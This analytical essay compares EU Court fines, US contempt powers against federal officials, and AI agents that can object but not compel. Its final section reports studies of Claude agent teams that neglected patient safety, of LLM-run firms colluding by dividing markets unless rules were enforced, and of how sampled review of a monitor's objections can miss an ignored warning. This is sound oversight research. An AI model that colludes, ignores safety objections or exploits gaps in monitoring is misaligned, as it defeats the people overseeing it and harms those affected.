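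On June 13, 2024, three and a half years after the ruling, the Court fined Hungary €200 million plus €1 million for each further day of noncompliance. Orbán's government did not pay the lump sum, and the Commission began deducting it from Hungary's EU funds that autumn. Hungarian officials responded by showing reporters buses that they said would take migrants to Brussels, an act of open defiance that the government evidently wanted voters to see.

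The EU was also withholding billions from Hungary over corruption, the courts, asylum and other matters. Orbán gave way on some of this. Hungary's parliament passed a judicial reform in May 2023, and that December the Commission made about €10 billion available. It did so the day before a summit at which the EU needed Orbán not to block membership talks with Ukraine, so critics suspected that the reform was not the only reason. Orbán changed very little on asylum, even though some of the withheld money depended on it.

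Péter Magyar, whose Tisza party defeated Orbán in April 2026, wants to end the fine but keep strict controls on the southern border. In September, Euronews' *Expiring migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines* (2026) reported that Hungarian and EU officials were considering whether Hungary might be able to end the fine by letting two temporary laws lapse, without softening border policy. Experts doubted that this would satisfy the Court. Коммерсантъ's *Венгрия приближается к отмене миграционного штрафа ЕС* (2026) identifies the laws as the "crisis caused by mass migration" regime and the embassy requirement, both due to expire at the end of 2026.

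Ending the embassy requirement would remove a real obstacle to claiming asylum. But if the police go on sending people to Serbia without hearing their claims, Hungary will have evaded the ruling. A Commission spokesman said in September that it was up to Hungary and the Court to examine what could be done (ma.hu, *Uniós szóvivő*, 2026), but Hungary has been negotiating with the Commission.

On December 2, Márton Hajdu, a Tisza member of parliament, said the fine could end soon, but the Commission still insisted on full compliance (Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026)). The Hungarian government's 2027 budget plan contains no money for the fine.

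### Fines, withheld funds or elections

| | Poland | Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| Court's original order or ruling | July 14, 2021 | December 17, 2020 |
| Court imposes fine | October 27, 2021 | June 13, 2024 |
| Amount | €1 million a day, halved from April 21, 2023 | €200 million, plus €1 million a day |
| End of fine | June 5, 2023 | Still running on December 2, 2026 |
| Approximate total | €557 million | €1.1 billion |
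| A year at €1 million a day, as a share of the economy | 0.06% | 0.18% |

Hungary's daily fine was about three times as large as Poland's relative to the size of its economy, but it achieved less. The most likely reason is that Orbán's asylum policy mattered more to him than the disciplinary chamber did to Law and Justice. He had built several campaigns around keeping migrants out, and Magyar's caution suggests that Magyar also thinks voters want strict borders. Probably few Poles felt as strongly about who disciplines judges, and Law and Justice could abolish one chamber while keeping most of its influence over the courts.

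Withholding funds probably did more than the fine to move Poland, and it also led Orbán to adopt a judicial reform. Federal grants had a similar effect on Southern school boards, which did roughly what the grants required and little more. But it was mostly the Commission and the national governments that withheld the funds. The Court issued rulings that they could turn into conditions for funding, and they could release the money when it suited them.

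Elections changed more than the fines did in Poland, but they have changed little so far in Hungary. The fines may have contributed to the changes of government, since both winning parties promised to repair relations with the EU and recover the billions it had withheld. But voters had many other reasons to want a change, and the withheld money was a much bigger campaign issue than the fines.

Two cases are not enough to separate these influences. Both governments faced fines and withheld funds at the same time, and both later lost power. They were also among the EU's most determined opponents of the Court, whereas most governments settle with the Commission long before it asks for a fine. If they settle to avoid paying, fines have their greatest effect in cases where the Court never imposes one.

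## Contempt of court when the United States government disobeys

Unlike the European Court of Justice, American federal judges can jail people who disobey them. They can also impose fines, and they have used both penalties on private parties and on state and local governments. These penalties have almost never taken effect against the federal government.

### Civil and criminal contempt

A judge who concludes that someone has disobeyed an order can find them in contempt, with or without imposing a penalty. In civil contempt, the judge usually tries to get the order obeyed by fining the person daily or jailing them until they comply. The judge can also make them compensate anyone harmed by their disobedience. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience with a fixed fine or jail term. It requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and Just Security's *The Continuing Saga of Chief Judge Boasberg's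 Contempt of Court Inquiry* (2026) explains that the person must have disobeyed deliberately or recklessly.

Daily fines can be very effective. *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (Parrillo, 2018) recounts how the city council of Yonkers, New York, refused to pass an ordinance that a housing desegregation settlement required. A federal judge imposed fines that rose to $1 million a day, more than the city's entire budget of about $920,000 a day. Yonkers closed libraries and laid off 630 workers before the council gave in.

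It is much less clear that a judge could fine a federal agency. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the federal government for money unless Congress has consented. In 1976 Congress consented to lawsuits that seek relief "other than money damages." Unlike a fine that compensates the plaintiff, a daily fine paid to the court doesn't look much like damages, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether an agency has to pay one. The Constitution also forbids spending that Congress has not approved, though Parrillo thinks an agency could probably pay a fine out of its existing budget.

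A judge could fine or jail the responsible official instead. But the government normally reimburses officials for what they have to pay because of their work. The marshals who would make the arrest work for the Justice Department, though a statute requires them to carry out federal court orders. The president can fire their leaders, but ordinary deputies have some protection against dismissal. Parrillo thought a president would call off the marshals only if the case was extremely important to the president, and found no sign that any president since the Civil War had considered doing so.

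A further weakness of criminal contempt is that the president can pardon anyone convicted of it, whereas he cannot pardon someone out of a civil contempt penalty. A Justice Department lawyer also normally prosecutes criminal contempt, though a judge can appoint a private lawyer if the department refuses.

### Parrillo's search for penalties

Parrillo, a Yale law professor, could learn little about what judges do in practice from published appeals court opinions, so his team also searched trial court records. Among opinions that seriously considered contempt against a federal agency, nearly all from after 1945, he found 67 in which a court had made a contempt finding at some point in the case. A search of trial court dockets since about 1990 added 15 more. It also found more than 1,400 lawsuits, about one a week, in which someone had asked for a contempt finding or a judge had considered one.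 Judges made no finding in the great majority of these lawsuits.

Penalties were much rarer than findings.

| Penalty | Cases in which a judge tried or seriously threatened it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on an agency | 13 | Blocked, except for three small fines that the government did not appeal |
| Jail for an official | 4 | Nobody spent more than a few hours in custody |
| Fine on an official | 9 | Three fines on officials of disobedient agencies stood, worth $2,000 to $6,500 each in 2017 dollars |

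In 1993 Judge Charles Richey came close to fining the Executive Office of the President. Journalists and activist groups had sued to stop the White House from destroying emails, and in January Richey declared its rules on keeping them unlawful. By May the office had replaced the rules with a single inadequate page, and backup tapes were deteriorating. Richey gave the office and the National Archives a month to fix both problems. After that they would owe $50,000 a day for the first week, $100,000 a day for the second and $200,000 a day for the third. The fines would have totaled $2.45 million over the three weeks, and the daily fine in the third week would have been a fifth of the two agencies' combined daily budget.

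The appeals court in Washington, D.C., suspended the fines six days before they were due to begin. It later threw out the contempt finding, on the grounds that Richey had declared the old rules unlawful but had not explicitly ordered anyone to write new ones.

Higher courts usually found a narrow reason of this kind. The Justice Department claimed sovereign immunity in fourteen of the cases about fines on agencies. Judges accepted the claim in four and protected the agency on case-specific grounds in the other ten. They also protected individual officials. In 1951 the same appeals court came within two days of jailing the secretary of commerce, but the Supreme Court kept postponing the penalty until the plaintiffs settled for much less than they had won. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, accused his colleagues of being unwilling to punish a government that broke the law.

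Judges have practical reasons to avoid imposing penalties for contempt. They often can't tell which official in a large agency is to blame, and a fine may use up money the agency needs to comply. Jailing the agency's head could disrupt work that has nothing to do with the case. But higher courts have avoided announcing that penalties are unavailable, and Parrillo thinks the uncertainty is useful to them, since even a remote chance of jail may worry an official.

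### Shame as a substitute for punishment

Penalties this rare can hardly explain why agencies usually obey in the end. Parrillo attributes their obedience to shame. Federal officials, and especially their lawyers, belong to professional communities that expect the government to obey courts, so a contempt finding can hurt their reputations even if it has no other consequence. Nearly all agencies have to use Justice Department lawyers, who need judges to trust them in future cases too.

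His evidence includes a 1985 report on the Environmental Protection Agency, which found that top managers worried about contempt and took it personally, "even though the threat is not real." He also found many agencies that ignored an order until a plaintiff asked for a contempt finding, then acted quickly. Agencies consistently told judges that they had a duty to obey, even while arguing that no court could penalize them.

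This is good evidence that the threat of a contempt finding works, but weaker evidence that shame is the reason. A contempt motion can also bring a neglected task to the attention of the agency's head, or lead to demands that officials find burdensome. *Negotiating the Federal Government's Compliance with Court Orders* (Parrillo, 2019) describes how judges require senior officials to testify as a "quasi sanction" to make the agency pay attention. An official might comply just to avoid testifying.

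The threat of contempt also does not always work quickly. One judge needed six years to get the government to send Medicare patients clearer notices when it denied them benefits. Many of Parrillo's cases concern orders that require an agency to act, where judges struggle to tell whether the agency is stalling or overworked, so his evidence comes largely from agencies that were slow, short of money or badly run. He had few cases in which the president's closest advisers wanted to disobey.

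Parrillo expected shame to work only while people thought official disobedience was rare, so judges who made many contempt findings might teach officials that disobedience is normal. He suspects judges sometimes hold back for this reason. Shame also depends on whose opinion an official cares about. Some officials, for example, have accepted a contempt finding rather than lose the respect of fellow scientists. In 2018 he warned that if the political parties grew far enough apart, members of one might see no shame in a contempt finding against one of their own.

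### How often judges found disobedience in 2025 and 2026

*Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) reports an Associated Press review of court records from the first fifteen months of Trump's second term. Trial judges ruled that the administration was violating an order in at least 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which courts had at least temporarily blocked its actions. That proportion implies that courts had blocked its actions in roughly 250 lawsuits.

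Other counts give very different numbers because they measure different things.

| Count | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, July 2025 | Lawsuits with a ruling against the administration in which it was accused of defying or frustrating the courts | 57 of 165 |
| Thanawala, May 2026 | Lawsuits, mostly over policy, in which a judge ruled that it had violated an order | At least 31 |
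| Thanawala, May 2026 | Violations that judges identified in individual immigration cases | More than 250 |
| Federal judges in Minnesota, January 2026 | Orders that the immigration agency violated in one state in one month | 96 |

The Post's share is 35%, nearly three times that of the Associated Press, mainly because the Post counted accusations. Plaintiffs may be wrong, and judges often take months to rule on their accusations or never do. But counting only formal rulings misses some violations. In four more lawsuits, judges criticized how the administration had responded to their orders but did not make a clear written finding.

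Each of the 250 immigration violations concerns one person. For example, officials failed to return someone's property or kept someone locked up after a judge ordered their release. These violations are better evidence of how an agency treats the people it detains than of whether the president's advisers accept a ruling against one of his policies. Just Security also tracks judges' doubts about the government, but that tracker covers a broader problem, including cases in which judges questioned whether the government's lawyers were telling the truth.

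These figures are not directly comparable with Parrillo's 82 contempt findings, since a judge can rule that an agency violated an order without holding anyone in contempt. Legal scholars and former judges told the Associated Press that they could recall at most a few violations in the full four-year terms of other recent presidents. Their memories may be incomplete, because Parrillo's dockets show that disputes over compliance were common long before Trump. This administration has also faced more than 700 lawsuits, and more orders bring more chances to violate one. But one in eight is a high rate regardless of the number of lawsuits, and specialists are unlikely to have forgotten dozens of such rulings.

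Much of the disobedience was evasion. Judge William Smith barred the Department of Homeland Security from requiring states to help with immigration enforcement to get disaster relief money. The department kept the requirement in some grants and added that it would apply only if a higher court lifted his order, which Smith called "ham-handed." In another case, a judge accused the Justice Department of "hallucinating new text" in an appeals court's order.

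### The administration's defense

A White House spokeswoman told the Associated Press that the administration would "continue to comply with lawful court rulings" and that higher courts had overturned unlawful ones. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, said that officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning."

The record partly supports him. In 15 of the 31 lawsuits, a higher court let the underlying policy go ahead, limited what the trial judge could do about the violation, or both. For example, Judge Sunshine Sykes in California struck down a policy of holding immigrants without a chance of release on bond. A senior Justice Department official said her ruling was not binding, and the detentions continued. She ruled against the government again in February 2026, but in March an appeals court blocked that decision because she had probably exceeded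 her authority by requiring bond hearings nationwide.

A government that wins on appeal may still have disobeyed, because a party has to follow an order until a court lifts it, even if the order turns out to be wrong. If officials had to obey only the rulings they considered lawful, a trial judge's order would have little effect until the Supreme Court confirmed it. In June 2025 Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that her colleagues were rewarding noncompliance. In about half of the 31 lawsuits, the administration had no help from a higher court.

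Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the lawsuits. Democratic presidents had appointed 22 of the judges who found violations, and Republican presidents had appointed seven. Plaintiffs often choose courts where they expect sympathetic judges, so this imbalance is weak evidence of whether the findings were fair.

### The deportation flights of March 2025

On March 14, 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which allows the government to deport citizens of a hostile nation during a war or invasion. He declared that a Venezuelan gang, Tren de Aragua, was invading the United States at the direction of Venezuela's government. The White House did not publish the proclamation that day, but officials began loading Venezuelans onto planes.

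Lawyers for some of them found out and sued in Washington, D.C., at 1:12 a.m. That morning James Boasberg, the chief judge of the federal trial court there, barred the government from deporting the five people named in the lawsuit, and officials took them off the planes. He scheduled a hearing about everyone else for that afternoon. Just Security reconstructs what happened next.

| Time on March 15 | Event |
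|---|---|
| About 4:00 p.m. | The White House publishes the proclamation |
| 5:00 | The hearing begins. The government's lawyer says he doesn't know whether any flights are planned |
| 5:22 | Boasberg pauses the hearing so that the lawyer can find out |
| 5:25 and 5:45 | Two planes take off |
| 6:45 | Boasberg says that anyone covered by the proclamation who is in the air must come back to the United States |
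| 6:48 | A Justice Department lawyer emails the agencies to tell them so |
| 7:25 | Boasberg's written order bars the government from "removing" these people but does not mention the planes |
| Just after midnight | The planes land in El Salvador |

El Salvador refused to accept the women on board and a Nicaraguan man, so American officials flew them back to the United States. The officials could evidently have brought everyone back, but they handed over the remaining men, more than a hundred of whom had been deported under the proclamation. The men spent four months in a prison notorious for its brutality before El Salvador sent them to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange.

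Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, later said she had made the decision after receiving legal advice from two senior Justice Department officials, Todd Blanche and Emil Bove. They reasoned that the written order was the one that counted, and that the men had already been "removed" before it was issued, when the planes left American airspace.

This reading has some support. Boasberg had told the lawyers that they didn't need to rush to write down his spoken order because a written one would follow, and the written one left out the instruction to bring people back. But the written order began "As discussed in today's hearing," and he would have had no reason to drop his main instruction within forty minutes without telling anyone. Blanche and Bove could have asked him what he meant, since his staff had been answering the government's emails all day. They also didn't consult the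 department's lawyers on the case, who were telling the agencies that nobody covered by the order should leave the planes. One of those lawyers had written at 7:18 that the question was urgent "to avoid contempt."

### Boasberg's contempt inquiry

The Supreme Court ruled in April 2025 that the men had sued in the wrong court, though all nine justices agreed that people facing deportation under the proclamation must get notice and a chance to challenge it. Boasberg's order had still been binding in March. Later in April he found probable cause that officials had committed criminal contempt, and offered to drop the matter if the government took back custody of the men.

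In August an appeals panel voted two to one to set that finding aside. Attorney General Pam Bondi, in a post quoted by Good Morning America, called Boasberg's order "failed judicial overreach at its worst." In November the full appeals court declined to revive the finding. The vote was eight to three, according to Bloomberg Government's *Contempt Probe Into Trump Deportations in Limbo Amid Court Fight* (2025). But several of the court's judges wrote that Boasberg could continue to investigate.

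Boasberg then collected written statements from Noem, Blanche and Bove. He also planned to question Drew Ensign, who had represented the government at the March hearing, and Erez Reuveni, a former Justice Department lawyer who alleged that Bove had told colleagues to ignore court rulings. Bove denies this, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boasberg Contempt Hearing for Noem Found on Appeal to Be 'Abuse'*.

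The testimony did not take place. On April 14, 2026, another panel ordered Boasberg to end the inquiry, again by two votes to one. The majority held that his written order was too unclear to support a criminal contempt charge, and that by investigating he was doing a prosecutor's job. Judge Michelle Childs dissented, arguing that a judge who looks for facts does not intrude on the executive branch's decisions.

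The same appeals court blocked Richey's fines against the White House in 1993, also because an order was not explicit enough. But by then Richey had already made his contempt finding and published his reasons. The 2026 panel stopped Boasberg before he could decide whether anyone was in contempt. If Parrillo is right that most of the pressure on officials comes from the finding itself, preventing one weakens judges much more than blocking a fine does.

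The full appeals court agreed to reconsider. Democracy Defenders Fund's *Brief of 204 Former Judges as Amici Curiae in Support of Respondents* (2026) argued that no court can exist without the power to punish contempt. The appeals court heard three hours of argument on September 29, 2026, and News From The States' *Appeals court poised to allow contempt probe of DHS deportation flights* (2026) reports that most of its judges seemed inclined to let the inquiry continue. The court did not say when it would rule.

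Brett Shumate, arguing for the Justice Department, insisted that the government had complied with the order and said that respecting court orders was "the right thing to do." According to Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry*, the department suggested that Boasberg refer Noem for prosecution and move on. That would leave out the lawyers who advised her and let the department, which Blanche himself was leading as acting attorney general by June 2026, make the first decision on whether to prosecute. The Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026) reports that Judge Cornelia Pillard said the case was really about whether courts "are at the mercy of the executive."

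Even if Boasberg wins, he may not want a trial. Just Security argues that Blanche and Bove must have known their advice was wrong, but doubts that a criminal trial would be the best response. Federal courts have almost never punished executive officials for disobeying an order outside the courtroom, and the president could pardon anyone convicted. A published court opinion detailing who did what might achieve nearly as much.

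In February 2026 Boasberg also tried to undo some of the harm by ordering the government to help certain deported men return so that they could challenge their removal. The government appealed that order too, and a panel heard the appeal in September.

### The Minnesota judges' list

In the winter of 2025–26, the administration sent thousands of immigration agents to Minnesota. Many of the people they arrested asked federal judges there to release them. One judge ordered the government to hold a bond hearing for a detained man within seven days or release him, and the government did neither.

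On January 26, 2026, Patrick Schiltz, the state's chief federal trial judge and an appointee of George W. Bush, ordered Todd Lyons, the acting head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), to appear in person and explain why he should not be held in contempt. Schiltz said he would cancel the hearing if ICE released the man, which it did.

Schiltz canceled the hearing two days later, but he attached to his order a list of 96 court orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases since the start of the month. His colleagues had compiled the list hurriedly, and he thought it substantially understated the problem. He wrote that ICE had probably violated more court orders that January than some federal agencies had in their entire existence.

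The threat of contempt worked on ICE as Parrillo describes. It got one man released within two days, without a fine or an arrest. But a judge can't summon the head of an agency to court 96 times in a month, and obeying in one case did not lead ICE to obey in the others. The list also doesn't separate deliberate disobedience from disorganization. An agency that arrests people faster than its lawyers can read the resulting orders will violate many of them without anyone deciding to. Shaming its leaders can still help, because they decide how many people to arrest and how many lawyers to assign.

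Publishing the list was risky if Parrillo is right about why shame works. It embarrassed ICE, but it also showed every official in the country that a federal agency could violate 96 orders in a month without paying a fine. JoAnna Suriani of Protect Democracy made a similar point to the Associated Press, saying "the danger is that this gets normalized." Her group tracks noncompliance and is involved in lawsuits against the administration.

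### When leaders are not ashamed

The emails from March 15 suggest that shame still influenced the people Parrillo had mostly studied. The Justice Department's trial lawyers tried hard that evening to get the order obeyed, and they mentioned contempt as a reason. Their efforts made no difference, because their superiors gave Noem different advice without telling the trial lawyers. Fear of contempt can restrain a government only if the people who feel it have some influence over the decision.

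Blanche and Bove had less to fear from other lawyers' disapproval because their careers depended on the president. Trump nominated Bove to a federal appeals court, where he now sits, and later nominated Blanche for attorney general. The episode did not disqualify them, though the nominations don't prove that Trump was rewarding either man for the flights. An ambitious official might reasonably conclude that angering a judge does little harm to a career in this administration.

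The administration has also tried to shame the judge. Trump called for Boasberg's impeachment, which Chief Justice John Roberts publicly rejected, and the Justice Department filed a misconduct complaint against Boasberg. Vice President JD Vance has suggested that the president could ignore court orders. Supporters who hear that a judge is biased may see a contempt finding as a sign that an official is doing the job well. In survey experiments, some voters similarly forgave leaders who said a court had wronged their side.

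Still, the administration has not claimed in court that it may disobey. Its lawyers argue about what words mean, say that an order did not cover what officials did, or cite a favorable ruling from a higher court. It also paid refunds after losing the tariff case in the Supreme Court, which suggests that it takes some courts more seriously than others. Denying a violation is useful, since it is the obvious defense to a contempt charge. But if officials had stopped caring altogether about the rule that they must obey court orders, they would have had little reason to back down in a third of the cases, since no one had penalized them for disobeying in the rest.

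## AI agents that can object but cannot compel

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by running code, editing files and sending messages. Companies increasingly use agents in teams and can assign one agent to check the others. Suppose the checking agent can read what the others do, object, explain why and report the problem, but cannot block an action, withhold money or punish anyone. It has even less power than an American judge, who can at least threaten an official with jail. Its objections change something only if another agent or a person acts on them.

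AI researchers have usually compared AI agents with people other than judges. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) draws on studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency and of the organizational failures behind the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has compared outside evaluators with bank examiners, and its own models with soldiers who refuse an order. Applying the evidence about courts to AI agents is therefore an inference, and it is stronger for some findings than for others.

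### Nine agents and a sepsis program

Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams of nine agents built on the same model. In each team, a project manager split the task into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message each other. The researchers used five Claude models and ran each one about thirty times in each arrangement.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' two goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

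No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14 people, so a program that kept to it would miss at least half of the cases. Catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445 or more. The agents had to choose between the goals, and the teams chose much less safely than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

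None of the agents had a reason to sabotage the work. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder kept to its own part, so the teams ran the finished program on real data less often than agents working alone. When an agent on a team noticed that the program was missing sick patients, it was also less likely to try to fix the problem.

The researchers then tried various ways of adding a check.

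| Arrangement | What the checking agents could do | Result on the sepsis task |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a partner, by other coders or by the manager | Withhold approval of a coder's part | Did not close the gap |
| The same, with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system | Withhold approval of a coder's part | Did not close the gap |
| Coders report safety concerns to the manager | Report only | Did not close the gap |
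| Every coder is responsible for safety | Fix any safety problem they saw | Did not close the gap |
| Group chat | Raise problems with everyone | Helped somewhat with two models |
| One coder is the safety lead | Edit any file | Worked with three models, uneven with two |
| The manager writes a safety document | Nothing beyond their usual work | Helped a little, inconsistently |
| Safety lead and safety document together | Edit any file | Closed the gap reliably |

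The arrangement closest to a checking agent required coders to report concerns to the manager, who then decided what to do. It failed, but this is only weak evidence that objections are useless, because coders could not report problems they had never looked for. The reviewers also failed, even though coders could not finish without their approval, so lack of power was evidently not the only problem.

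Courts have an advantage over the reviewers because someone who has been harmed hires a lawyer and tells the judge exactly what went wrong. Nobody brought the reviewers a complaint. Each of them examined one part of a program, and every part could look fine while the whole program sent sick people home.

### Noticing a problem and fixing it

Srinivasan and colleagues also estimated how much of the gap came from each step. Across the five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams' programs. The gap fell to 18 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone in a run had tested the whole program, to 17 after they added whether anyone had discovered the harm, and to 4 after they added whether anyone had tried to fix it.

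On these figures, failing to act explains more of the gap than failing to look. Inaction was also the larger problem after *Brown v. Board of Education*, since everyone knew that Southern schools were still segregated. But the split between the steps is rough, because an agent has to discover a problem before it can fix it, and the result could have been different if the researchers had added the steps in another order.

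The measurements also have a weakness. Before another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded what the agents had done, the researchers told it how each run had turned out. It had to quote evidence for every behavior it recorded, but knowing that the program had missed many patients may still have affected how it read the transcripts.

The safety document raised the share of cases caught by about 15 percentage points on average, without making teams test the program or discover harm more often. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. Hamilton expected judges to have a similar effect on legislators, but the agents were responding only to a written rule.

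The results were less clear in two other tasks. Teams that built a news recommender put more misinformation in its top 50 articles than single agents did, by about 3 percentage points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points with the other models. Adding both a safety lead and a safety document nearly closed this gap for every model except Opus 4.6. Diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. In the second task, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted to evade sanctions or manipulate voters. With Opus 4.1, teams that had an ethics lead with authority over them wrote proposals that scored better on ethics than a single agent's.

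All of these agents were Claude models working toward a shared goal. The experiments therefore show how a check works among agents that are careless about safety, much as Costa Rica's constitutional chamber usually dealt with slow officials. They do not show what happens when an agent gains something by ignoring an objection. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### Bans with and without enforcement

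*Institutional AI* (2026) gave agents such a reason. Its agents ran competing firms in simulated Cournot markets, where each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Firms that sell in two markets can collude by dividing them, so each firm has one largely to itself.

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the study. Two firms with no costs sell in two markets, and the price in each market is 100 minus total output. If the firms compete, each sells 33.3 units in each market at a price of 33.3 and earns about 2,222 in all. If they take one market each, each sells 50 units at a price of 50 and earns 2,500. Each firm gains 278, and buyers pay 50% more per unit. A written ban does not change these profits, but a fine of 1,000 makes collusion unprofitable if the chance of being caught is above 28%.

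The study compared three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rules against collusion. In the second, their instructions banned it. In the third, a separate system enforced public rules while the market was running and kept a log that nobody could alter. The agents divided the markets least under enforcement.

Nobody objected when an agent broke the written ban, so it was like a constitution without a court, while the enforced rules were like a court with its own police. The study did not test the case in between, in which an agent watches the market and objects publicly but cannot impose a penalty. We therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the penalties and how much from the monitoring.

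The safety document in the sepsis experiment was also only text, but it helped. The difference may be that the coders gained nothing by ignoring it, while the firms earned more by colluding. If so, an objection without enforcement should work best where the other agents gain little by ignoring it. Courts similarly have more success with overloaded agencies than with governments that have built campaigns on a policy.

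### Evaluators whose main power is to publish

Some AI companies now let outside researchers work in their offices and report on the risks of their models. These human evaluators have powers close to those of an AI agent that checks others. They can investigate and publish, but they cannot stop a company from training or releasing a model.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore wants outsiders to see that information and report their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic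 cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to redact certain categories of information, and it decides what belongs in them.

Three weeks later METR published two reports that show what these terms mean in practice. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR was evidently willing to disagree with its host in public, since it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

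The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible because the report is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but readers cannot check it. They also have to trust METR's judgment of the redacted evidence, much of which METR said could be interpreted in several ways.

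OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, set narrower terms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks to study OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behavior such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on their requests for more access and can ask for redactions.

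Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But its full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also complain to the committee about access or redactions. The people responsible for overseeing the company will therefore see its objections, even when the public does not. A few informed board members who are willing to confront the company's executives might do more than the many voters on whom Vanberg's courts rely.

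Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the people who control them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

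Critics think these limits go too far. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak with other employees.

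An evaluator's right to report a company's refusal resembles a contempt finding without a penalty. It is valuable because a company that withholds something important will at least have to explain why. But readers can't tell from a refusal to confirm a statement whether the company was hiding a danger or protecting a trade secret, and if evaluators report many refusals, people may stop paying attention.

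Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is socially too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. He is right that comparing METR to bank examiners makes it look like a stronger check than it is, since examiners work for a regulator that can penalize a bank, and the bank can't dismiss them.

But Gyges wrote before METR published its November reports, and his conclusion now looks too strong. Anthropic could end METR's access after a critical report, but doing so would draw attention to the report, much as Roosevelt's plan for the Supreme Court turned allies against him. NPR writes that METR's findings alarmed people in the field and led some to call for new regulation. Those reactions still fall far short of changing a company's decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*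 (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight. Anthropic plans to propose ways for governments to support evaluators' funding, access and independence by December 15. Evaluators with public funding and a legal right of access would be much harder for a company to remove.

### Who has to act, and who notices

Some court rulings take effect by themselves, but an agent's objection does so only if the other agents need its approval to continue, which gives it a veto. Otherwise, the team's designers must decide who receives objections and what the recipient has to do. In the sepsis experiment, the manager received them and could respond in any way. A stricter rule could require the team to pause until a person answers, or require a written answer within an hour.

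Even modest rules like these might help, as Costa Rica's published monitoring did. A team of cooperative agents is probably more like the slow officials there than like a defiant government.

The exposure that Vanberg's model requires should be easier to arrange for agents than for legislatures, because a computer can record every objection and everything the team did next, but somebody has to read the records. Suppose a checking agent reviews 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. It objects to 9 of the harmful actions and to 2% of the harmless ones, or about 200. Only 9 of its roughly 209 objections, about 4%, are correct, so a busy supervisor will soon learn to dismiss them all.

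Checking a random sample of objections is better at catching a team that often ignores them than one that ignores a single important one. If a supervisor checks 2% of objections, a team that wrongly ignores 50 has a 64% chance of being caught at least once. A team that wrongly ignores one has a 2% chance, however important that objection was. Courts benefit from journalists and opposition politicians who look for the important cases. An AI team would need something similar, such as a rule that sends objections about irreversible actions straight to a person.

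### Who bears the cost

Officials who disobey a court may lose money, votes or their colleagues' respect. An AI agent has none of these to lose unless its designers build in something similar. The simulated firms responded to enforcement in a game where the aim was profit, but a coding agent has no profit to lose, so a fine would not deter it.

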